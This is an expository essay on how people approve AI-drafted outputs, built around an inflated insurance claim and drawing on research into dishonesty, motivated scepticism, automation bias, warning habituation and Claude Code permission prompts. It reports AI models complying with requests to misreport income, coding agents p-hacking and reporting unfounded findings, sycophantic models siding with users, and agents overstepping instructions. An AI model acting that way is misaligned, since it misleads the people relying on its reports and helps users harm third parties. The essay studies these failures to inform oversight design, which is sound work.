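If their result carries over to insurance, a claimant who has to tick "I have checked this" becomes more likely to find the missing $3,000 item but no more likely to remove a $3,000 overstatement. Across many such claims, the insurer would have more assurances of accuracy, but the remaining errors would favour claimants more. The tick is therefore poor evidence that the total is right, though it may still help to assign responsibility, because it makes it harder for the claimant to say later that she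 never looked.

General reminders to be honest have mostly had less effect than hoped in real tax systems. Kennedy, Linos and colleagues (2020), in *2018 Tax Filing Season Honesty and Accuracy Nudge*, studied 11,557 people in California who used a commercial tax program. Near the start, about half saw an optional box acknowledging their responsibility to file honestly and accurately. The box had no detectable effect on income reported or tax paid. After capping extreme values, the researchers could rule out an increase of $15 or more in the average tax bill. Many people may hardly have noticed the box, since fewer than one in 200 opened the explanation beside it. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* reports no detectable effect from messages shown just before the tax form in a much larger trial, of 627,242 people filing online in Guatemala.

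Oaths have a slightly better record in experiments. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small average reduction of 0.13 standard deviations, though in one of its studies the oath increased dishonesty. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, 41 percent of messages in a game were dishonest among participants offered a truth-telling oath to sign, compared with 56 percent among the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The oath worked mainly against lies that benefited the sender at the receiver's expense, the kind relevant here. Signing an oath is more deliberate than ticking a box, so a designer shouldn't expect the box to work as well.

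### Testing unwelcome results harder

Some people may let favourable errors through because they examine good news less carefully than bad news, not because of inertia or any intention to cheat. Psychologists call this motivated scepticism, and Ditto and Lopez (1992) demonstrated it in three experiments in *Motivated Skepticism*.

In one experiment, participants used a strip of yellow paper to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had made up. The strip never changed colour. The researchers told some participants that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those who were told it meant they had the deficiency waited longer before deciding that the test was complete, and they were more likely to test the strip again. Across this experiment and a similar one, people with unfavourable results also rated the test as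 less accurate and thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have spoiled it.

In the remaining experiment, which did not concern health, participants judged which of two students was more intelligent, believing that they would work closely with the one they chose. They needed less information to conclude that an unlikeable student was less intelligent than the other than to conclude that he was more intelligent.

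The claimant could behave in the same way without deciding to overclaim. If the AI produces a total of $3,000, she thinks it looks low and goes back to the receipts, but if it produces $9,000, she is pleasantly surprised and stops there. A motivated sceptic like her may sincerely believe that she has checked enough, whereas the wilfully ignorant people in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment could guess that a click might reveal a reason to give up money.

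Ditto and Lopez's experiments show only that the standard of evidence people apply can depend on what they hope to find. Nobody lost money when participants accepted a welcome result too quickly. A claimant who knows that the insurer will pay for a mistake may check more carefully than they did, or may have a stronger reason to stop checking.

### From tax returns to AI drafts

Fonseca and Grimshaw's participants filed tax returns for a fictional person, and the most they could gain, by declaring no income, was £13.56. Larger sums make it more tempting to leave an error in, but also more serious, so it isn't clear how real stakes would change the results. In a questionnaire afterwards, 57 percent explained their choices as following the rules or instructions. Some of them may have been trying to complete the task correctly more than to be honest with a tax authority.

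In the tax studies, the draft also came from the tax authority. Some participants may have trusted its figure, worried that changing it would attract an audit, or felt that the authority alone was to blame for a mistake in its own form. If a claimant's own AI assistant drafts her insurance claim, the insurer did not make the error, so she may feel worse about exploiting it. She may also blame the AI. Experiments on people who delegate dishonest tasks to AI are more directly relevant to that possibility.

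A participant who saw only one of the two payments on the tax authority's form could also infer that the authority had missed the other. The claimant's draft comes from her own assistant, so she learns nothing from it about the insurer's records, though she might if the insurer supplied the software.

Checking was also easier in the experiment than it would be for her. Participants compared a few fields with a short profile, while she has to check a long list of items against a pile of receipts and estimate what some of the used items were worth. If a third of participants left a wrong figure in place with the right one in front of them, inertia could easily be stronger with a longer draft.

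Many participants were honest even when dishonesty was safe. Each participant rolled a die in private to determine one expense, and claiming a six instead of a one was worth £2 with no risk of a penalty. In an earlier version of their paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw report that the claimed rolls did not differ significantly overall from those of a fair die, and that fives and sixes were, if anything, less common than expected. A few people misunderstood how expenses affected their tax, so honesty may not be the whole explanation. But just over half of those who received the plain too-low form also replaced the prefilled figure with the correct one, even though this cost them £5.42 and an audit would probably never have recovered the money.

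## How users shape an output before they approve it

In the tax experiments, someone else had decided what the draft said before the participant saw it. The claimant with the burst pipe has much more influence over her draft. She tells the AI assistant what she wants, chooses which photographs and receipts to upload, can ask for another draft if she dislikes the first, and may rate the result. By the time she is asked to approve the claim, she may have contributed as much to the inflated $9,000 total as the AI did.

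A designer who looks only at the final approval misses how the user shaped the output. Suppose a claimant writes "get me as much as you can", leaves out the receipt showing that the sofa was second-hand, and rejects two drafts for $6,000 before approving a third for $9,000. In a log of approvals, she looks the same as a claimant who asked once, uploaded everything and read every line. Measuring how many errors she catches wouldn't help much either, because she helped cause the error in this claim.

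### Setting a goal instead of telling a lie

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they delegate a task to a machine. Each participant privately observed ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point reported. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how these participants could instruct it.

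| What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Picked one of three example datasets (honest, partly dishonest, always six) to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. The second had 801 and made delegation optional. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

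Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable each instruction is to give. A person who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a one, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine. But the rule-writers were also less honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected, so delegating may make cheating easier even when the instruction is explicit.

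One weakness is that the researchers had to infer honesty from a reported number in one condition and from a dial setting in another. A participant might turn the dial towards profit without thinking of it as a request to lie. But the main findings held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they compared reported die rolls instead of the three categories of honesty.

A claims tool that opens with a slider for "maximise my payout" would resemble the dial. If the claimant instead has to enter the age and purchase price of each item, she must state any falsehood herself. Köbis and colleagues likewise advise designers to avoid interfaces that let users easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their instructions.

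Users can also influence the result by choosing which AI to use. In a supplementary study, participants could pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. They were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A claimant with three AI assistants on her phone could similarly use whichever one gives the highest prices for furniture.

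### When the agent could refuse

People mostly instruct today's AI systems in ordinary language, so Köbis and colleagues also had 390 participants write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

People complied with requests for full cheating less often than AI models did. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them more if they complied. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that these people complied with 42 percent of requests for full cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. When the researchers passed such requests to three other models, GPT-4o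 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent.

A second task was closer to the claimant's situation. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, 35 percent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. Human agents complied with 26 percent of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 percent. Here participants did ask for slightly more cheating from machines. On average, they intended a machine to declare 82.9 percent of their income and a human agent 85.0 percent.

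A person who prepares someone else's paperwork is an informal check, since they may refuse to write down something false. That check weakens if an obedient AI does the drafting instead, even if claimants are no greedier than before.

The researchers also tested three messages meant to make the models refuse: a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that inaccurate reporting in this task is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each message either in the system instructions, which a developer sets in advance, or at the end of the participant's request. The messages generally reduced compliance, and the ban at the end of the request worked best in both tasks. In the tax task, the statement about dishonesty had no detectable effect when it was in the system instructions. The messages reduced compliance most in GPT-4, the oldest model.

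An insurer that supplies the drafting software could add a similar ban, such as "do not price a used item as new", to every request. It cannot do this with an assistant that the claimant brings herself. The compliance rates are also out of date, because all four models came out in 2023 or 2024 and there seems to be no direct replication with newer ones.

### Loan officers who tried again

Loan officers at a European bank controlled the inputs to an automated decision that affected their pay. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines the bank's records of 242,011 consumer loan applications from between May 2008 and June 2010. The officers entered figures such as income and debts, which a scoring model used to decide which applicants were eligible. They could not overrule a rejection, but they could change the figures and run the model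 again. They earned a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary based on the volume of loans they made, regardless of whether borrowers repaid.

The model rated applicants from 1, the best, to 24. Until the end of 2008, the bank accepted ratings of 14 or better. Officers ran the model an average of 2.09 times for applicants whose first rating was 14, and 3.23 times for those whose first rating was 15, which just missed the cut-off. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off to 11, and the jump moved to the new cut-off, from 1.93 runs at a rating of 11 to 2.76 at 12.

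One officer entered an application for a €4,000 loan from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The model rated it 12, one step short of approval. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a passing rating of 11. She then changed the debts to €19,000, got another rejection, put them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

An extra run is not always suspicious, since an officer may be correcting a typing error. Berg and colleagues used later defaults to test whether the changes were honest corrections. If they were, loans with the same final rating should have been about equally risky however many runs they took. Before the cut-off changed, 7.09 percent of loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had run the model once or twice, compared with 12.15 percent if the officer had run it more than twice.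 At the new cut-off of 11, the rates were 7.83 and 10.11 percent. Away from the cut-offs, the difference was not significant. The first rating also predicted default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not.

The published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) reports that manipulation was widespread and that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

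A user with a stake in the outcome can also bias a decision without entering anything false. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a large American bank that changed the pay of about half of its small-business loan officers in one region in 2005. Those officers, who interviewed applicants and had some discretion over approval, now received 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus based mainly on loan volume. On the new pay, they made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 24 percent. They received no more applications than before, and the approved loans looked as sound on paper as earlier ones. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers overlooked unfavourable information they had learned about applicants but that did not appear in the figures.

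The bank assigned officers to the scheme based on which personnel database held their records, not at random, but the two groups' applications and loans were similar the year before. A claimant who uploads every receipt except the one for her second-hand sofa behaves in much the same way. Each document she submits is genuine, and checking the claim against those documents reveals nothing wrong.

### Ten tries at a favourable answer

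An AI's answers can vary from one attempt to the next, so a user may get a different result without changing any inputs. If each attempt has a chance r of producing an unfounded favourable answer, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 5 percent chance (r) of producing a favourable answer, the chance of getting at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Fourteen attempts raise it above 50 percent, and 59 raise it to 95 percent.

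Repeated asking also makes a favourable answer weaker evidence for whoever relies on it. Suppose an insurance policy pays the full price of a new replacement for some items, and claimants ask an AI whether their sofas qualify. Half of the sofas do, and the AI answers correctly 95 percent of the time whether or not the sofa qualifies. If each claimant asks once, 95 percent of the yeses are right. If each claimant instead asks up to ten times and stops at the first yes, almost everyone with a qualifying sofa gets a yes, but so do 40 percent of the others. The chance that a yes is right falls to 1/(1 + 0.40), or 71 percent, although the AI is as accurate as before.

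Real attempts are rarely independent. If the AI misreads a blurred receipt the same way every time, asking again changes nothing, but a claimant who rewords her question after each refusal may raise r well above 5 percent.

Asking again can be reasonable, because a second draft may include an item that the first one missed. The bias comes from asking repeatedly until the user gets an answer they like. Motivated scepticism can lead someone to do this in good faith.

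### Asking an AI for a significant result

A researcher who wants a publishable finding can have an AI agent try many outcomes, subgroups and methods in one session and report whichever result looks best, a practice called p-hacking. Statistical tests commonly use a threshold that lets a "significant" result appear 5 percent of the time when no effect exists, so each extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

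In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The prompt asked for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent and GPT-6-Luna 98 percent. By the formula above, even 54 percent is the rate expected from picking the best of about fifteen independent tests. The prompt did not ask the agents to cheat, and it encouraged them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

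A reviewer who checked the submitted analysis might find no fault in it, because the error lay in choosing the analysis after seeing the data. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data with no effect, the programs gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9 percent of the time, about as often as they should.

Gunsilius and colleagues correct for this by running the agent again on many smaller samples of the same data. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis in 10.1 percent of the samples where that analysis gave a result at least as favourable as the original one, but in 0.31 percent of the others. They use this difference to estimate how much the agent's choice depended on the result, and adjusting for it lowered the false-positive rate to 5.1 percent.

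The correction took 640 reruns for each analysis, and it can miss real effects. In a version of the data with a true effect, a test chosen in advance detected it 79 percent of the time, while the corrected test, with fewer reruns, detected it about half the time. The method also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the data and never revised it after seeing results, so it can't correct for a researcher who rewrites her request after each disappointing answer.

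More explicit requests can change an agent's conclusion without changing its estimates much. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two agents use real survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs under a neutral prompt. When the prompt told it to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20. For Codex, running GPT-5.5, the number of supporting runs rose only from 3 to 5.

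Under the slanted prompt, Claude Code reached its conclusions mostly by leaving out the rule it had set in advance for deciding whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Only 2 of 20 conclusions quoted that rule, compared with half under the neutral prompt. Telling the agents only that the researcher believed the hypothesis made little difference to their conclusions.

Choosing a more capable model may not solve the problem. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated data on hospital mergers with a known right answer. The models that did best under neutral instructions were often the most likely to change their conclusions when the prompt contained a hint about the desired outcome.

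*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's staff analyse trials of product changes. Some users asked whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, or whether there was a valid reason to drop a date that prevented one. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing unfavourable days. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but it explains that an agent makes it more likely because it can run another comparison in seconds, whereas an analyst's limited time used to restrict such searches. Meta now audits completed sessions for such searches.

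Researchers who use a language model to label or generate data can also adjust the prompt until they get the result they want. Thomas, Gligoric and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to an analysis in advance and apply it to the next model, since they can't have tuned their prompts to it.

### Ratings as a training signal

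An interested user can also affect drafts that other people will receive. Developers train chat models partly on how people rate or compare answers, which makes the kinds of answer people prefer more likely. This improves accuracy only if people prefer accurate answers. The claimant has a reason to rate the $9,000 draft above the $6,000 one, and the insurer, who would object, rates neither.

Training on approved outputs can create the same problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, claimants' one-sided corrections left the average approved claim $120 too high. If a developer used those approved claims as examples of correct ones, the next model could learn to overstate claims, even though the first model had no such bias on average.

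Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that users reward an AI for siding with them. The researchers measured sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, in 11 models by how often they endorsed what a user had done. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Even when users of an online forum had judged that the person asking for advice was in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

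In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than those who talked to a less agreeable one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the conflict, for example by apologising. They rated the sycophantic AI's answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The effects on judgment were larger in another experiment from the same paper, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts.

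Participants only stated their intentions, so it isn't known whether fewer of them apologised. No one heard the other side of the real conflicts either, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. But ratings rose as willingness to make amends fell, and a developer who trained on those ratings would teach the model to take the user's side.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

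Recent models are more sycophantic on some tasks than others. In an Anthropic study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, quoted in a blog post by Simon Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Furtmann and Gerard, 2026) had models review descriptions of research methods and found false reassurance "essentially absent", even when the user sounded confident or claimed authority. The models more often erred by recommending changes to sound methods.

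A model that criticises a method when asked to review it may still search for a flattering result when asked to find one. Designers should therefore test the model on requests that users with a stake in the result are likely to make, rather than rely on a general sycophancy score.

### Keeping the earlier attempts

The software should save the approved output with a record of how it was produced. For the insurance claim, that record should include the claimant's instructions, every file she uploaded or removed, each draft she discarded, her edits, and the time and model version for each attempt. A researcher's record should also include the analyses the agent ran but did not report.

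At the bank that Berg and colleagues studied, the official systems kept only the last run of the scoring model. The researchers could detect the loan officers' manipulation because a rarely used risk-management system had kept the earlier runs. Most loan officers did not know about that system. If they had known, they might have manipulated less, or worked out which figures would pass before entering any.

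An insurer can learn a lot from discarded attempts. In the sofa example, a yes on its own is right 71 percent of the time when everyone asks up to ten times. A yes that follows nine noes is almost certainly wrong, as long as the attempts were independent and the inputs stayed the same.

The number of attempts alone is a poor sign of dishonesty, because a careful claimant may produce several drafts as she adds things she forgot. The changes between drafts are more useful. A higher total can be justified if she added a receipt, but not if she only reworded her request for more money. In the bank's data, default rates were higher when officers spent less time on each run, and when they had lowered the debts or costs entered for an applicant, which they could do by leaving something out.

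The record is incomplete if people can work outside the recorded software. A claimant can try ten prompts in her own AI assistant and paste the best answer into the insurer's form, which then shows a single attempt. Recording therefore works best when the organisation that relies on the output also supplies the software.

If the insurer can read every question, honest users may hesitate to ask what their policy covers. As a compromise, the insurer could at first see only the changes in inputs and amounts, and open the full conversation only if it audits the claim.

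## Telling inattention apart from self-interest

A record of the claimant's instructions, uploads and discarded drafts can show how her claim reached $9,000 but may not show why she approved it. She may have skimmed a long list and missed the inflated prices, or she may have noticed them and left them in.

Inattention and self-interest need different remedies. In the earlier example, 1,000 draft claims contain 50 overstatements and 50 understatements of $3,000 each. Suppose that claimants notice 40 percent of the errors and that a clearer screen, meant to remedy inattention, would raise this to 80 percent. If they correct everything they notice, the new screen cuts the number of flawed claims from 60 to 20. If they correct only the errors that cost them money, they fix 40 understatements instead of 20 and leave all 50 overstatements in. The new screen then doubles the average overpayment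 from $60 to $120 per claim.

An insurer can also make the opposite mistake by threatening honest claimants with penalties when the problem is that they have too many items to approve.

Most people in the experiments below gained nothing by approving an error except the time they saved by not checking for it. The results therefore show how many errors people can approve without a serious conflict of interest.

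### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine did not point it out (an error of omission), or to follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it or even when other information contradicts it (an error of commission). The claimant makes an error of omission if she overlooks a ruined rug that the AI left off the list, and an error of commission if she accepts the AI's price for the sofa when her receipt shows a lower one. Either kind of error can gain or lose her money.

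Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes one of the founding experiments. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map required a response. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

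Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

The students who used the aid didn't check it, even though they thought it was right only about 82 percent of the time. It was actually right 94 percent of the time, so excessive faith in the aid doesn't explain why they didn't check. The aid also improved their overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89, so they had good reason to use it.

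Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Neither kind of error fell significantly when students worked with a second crew member, saw the word "Verify" with each instruction, or were told they must check every instruction. When the researchers explained the two kinds of error in advance, students followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 instead of 3.84, but missed as many unannounced events as before.

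Research on newer AI systems also finds automation bias, though its strength varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Effort had a similar effect in Fonseca and Grimshaw's tax experiment when participants had to tick a box before they could edit a figure.

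People can also trust an AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing a recommendation. They switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0 percent of the time in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, so an approver who often objects may not be good at finding errors. The study measured only errors of commission, so it doesn't show how often people overlook something an AI has left out.

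People also need to learn about an AI's mistakes before they can adjust their trust in it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions on science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an AI. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the AI's record made no reliable difference: the one that had always been right persuaded them 38 percent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 48 percent.

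The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run averaged 47 percent, although each question had only two possible answers. Many participants may therefore have lacked the knowledge to see that the AI was wrong, whereas the claimant knows a lot about her own sofa. But she rarely gets feedback either. If the insurer pays $9,000 without comment, she learns nothing about errors she missed, and if she knew about the inflated prices, she learns that the insurer paid them anyway.

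### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A common proposal is to make people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The reasoning is that people anchor on an answer they see early. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI's decision more often when they saw it before reaching their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier work in which deciding first reduced over-reliance.

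A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, and summarised in *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), found no such benefit. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90 percent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent. Only six of them (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 37.5 percent said so.

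Some of the physicians recorded their own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this did not improve their performance. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw its answer first. With so few participants, that gap may be due to chance. The task covered one diagnostic skill, 38 percent of the physicians were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. Still, physicians have no obvious reason to want a wrong diagnosis, so self-interest probably doesn't explain why they failed to override the AI.

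Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found that people who had already committed to an answer readily moved towards the AI's. Their paper is about scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In the first study, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a best guess, talked to an AI they knew was right most of the time, and then answered again.

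The participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the answer the AI gave when asked each question directly. The probability they assigned to that answer rose from 53 to 81 percent, though they moved towards it less when it was wrong. Participants who first read arguments for both options also did better on the questions the AI got wrong, although their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

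More time and effort did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial view, read an AI's answer and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Their final accuracy was 73 to 74 percent, again close to the AI's 75. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

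Money didn't seem to help much either. One batch of freelancers could earn $15 for each correct answer, and they scored only slightly higher than an earlier batch paid a flat rate. Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to the two batches at random, and they also changed the instructions, so this is weak evidence about pay. But these participants were checking answers in fields they didn't know, and they wanted to be right and worked at it, so simple inattention is a poor explanation for their mistakes.

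Having approvers make their own judgment before they see the AI's draft probably works best when they have independent knowledge. If the claimant writes down $6,000 before she sees the draft, a total of $9,000 will stand out. Her written estimate removes one excuse for missing the error but gives her no new reason to correct it. She could also enter $9,000 as her own estimate.

### Habituation

A person can distrust an AI and still approve its fiftieth request without reading it. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain how this happens in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. When someone first sees a warning, the brain forms a mental model of it, then automatically compares later warnings with that model and responds less to those that match. The model fades during a break, so attention partly recovers. A warning that looks different attracts attention again because it doesn't match the model.

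People start to tune out repeated warnings quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain scans and found a sharp drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning. In a later study, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while they looked at images of software, including security warnings. On average, their eyes came to rest on 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to prevent the decline. Attention declined more slowly for warnings that changed between showings, for example by adding a symbol or turning the background red.

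They also ran a field experiment to test whether people who pay less attention accept more risks. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had built. Some apps asked for permission to charge the user's credit card, delete photos, record sound at any time or sell browsing data. The researchers had told the students to refuse such apps, and the students had passed a quiz on which permissions were risky.

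| Warning | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Same appearance every time | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed habituation but did not stop it. In the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7 percent if the warning always looked the same and by about 1.2 percent if its appearance changed. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, or about 71 in three weeks. Over 71 warnings, these reductions compound to 85 percent for the fixed design and 57 percent for the changing one.

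The students believed a bad choice could harm their phones and might cost them course credit, so habituation can affect people who have something to lose. But refusing an app also meant finding another one to rank, which gave them a small incentive to accept. Refusing was equally inconvenient in both groups, so the difference between the two designs is stronger evidence of habituation than the overall decline is.

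Habits can also carry over from one kind of screen to another. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested 12 versions of a consent dialog, with different wording and buttons, on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The researchers argue that this happened because software licence agreements have taught people to accept anything that looks like one. An approval screen with a box of dense text above an "I agree" button may trigger this habit the first time someone sees it.

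More than half of those users spent less than eight seconds on the dialog, according to a passage that Sauro quotes in *Do Users Read License Agreements?* In Sauro's own data on about 2,500 people installing software, the median time on the licence page was six seconds. He estimates that no more than 8 percent could have read the whole agreement. But he adds that there is little point in reading terms one can't negotiate, since anyone who declines them can't use the software. A quick click may therefore reflect a reasonable judgement that reading won't change anything.

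The claimant can edit her draft, so reading it could change the result. A coding agent's permission prompt is more like a licence agreement if refusing it stops the task.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approval of an AI agent's actions. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks with its agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not that it concerned their approvals.

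Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6 percent). An automated classifier, which decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). These included 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would therefore have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

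Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. If it wasn't, people who reached their fiftieth prompt may have clicked faster from the start. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in the session. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from earlier work, failed to understand the command or not cared what it did.

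The participants worked in a test environment with no project of their own to protect, so the experiment measured how well people with almost nothing at stake catch errors. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete her own work. She might also approve a risky shortcut that helped her finish on time and left someone else to deal with the damage. The 13.6 percent figure doesn't reliably predict either case.

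Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission prompts with the classifier by default, so it had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of human approval. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and it called the change "arguably a regression" for users who carefully review every action.

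In real use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many of them click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because most prompts are probably harmless.

The company's data on settings is more informative. The company reports that 62 percent of users have either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks off. These users have decided that the protection isn't worth the interruptions. That may be sensible when only their own files are at risk. When a mistake could destroy a shared database, they get uninterrupted work while other people bear some of the risk.

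Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. This comparison is less reliable than the experiment because users chose their own settings and may have used the two modes for different work.

### Why users reject more plans than prompts

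Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task before it starts. Users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts, so people evidently don't approve everything an agent shows them.

Self-interest may explain part of the gap. If a developer approves a plan for the wrong feature, she may lose an afternoon, so she has a reason to read it. Approving a command that exposes a customer's data may do her no harm that day. If self-interest is the main explanation, users will reject plans that waste their time but accept plans that save them time by putting others at risk, such as plans that skip the security tests.

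Plans are also rarer than prompts, so the developer has less opportunity to become habituated to them. They are easier to judge too, because a plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the developer knows what she asked for. To judge a shell command, she may need to know what each option does and which files it will affect.

A developer may reject a plan that contains no error because she has changed her mind, thought of a better approach or remembered a detail she wants to add. The agent may also propose unsuitable plans much more often than dangerous commands. The 39 percent is therefore not a detection rate, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these explanations.

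A designer could reasonably replace many small approvals with a few larger ones, especially if people are approving dozens of prompts an hour. However, approval of a sound plan does not cover a later action that departs from it, such as sending an auditor the raw invoices instead of the totals. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

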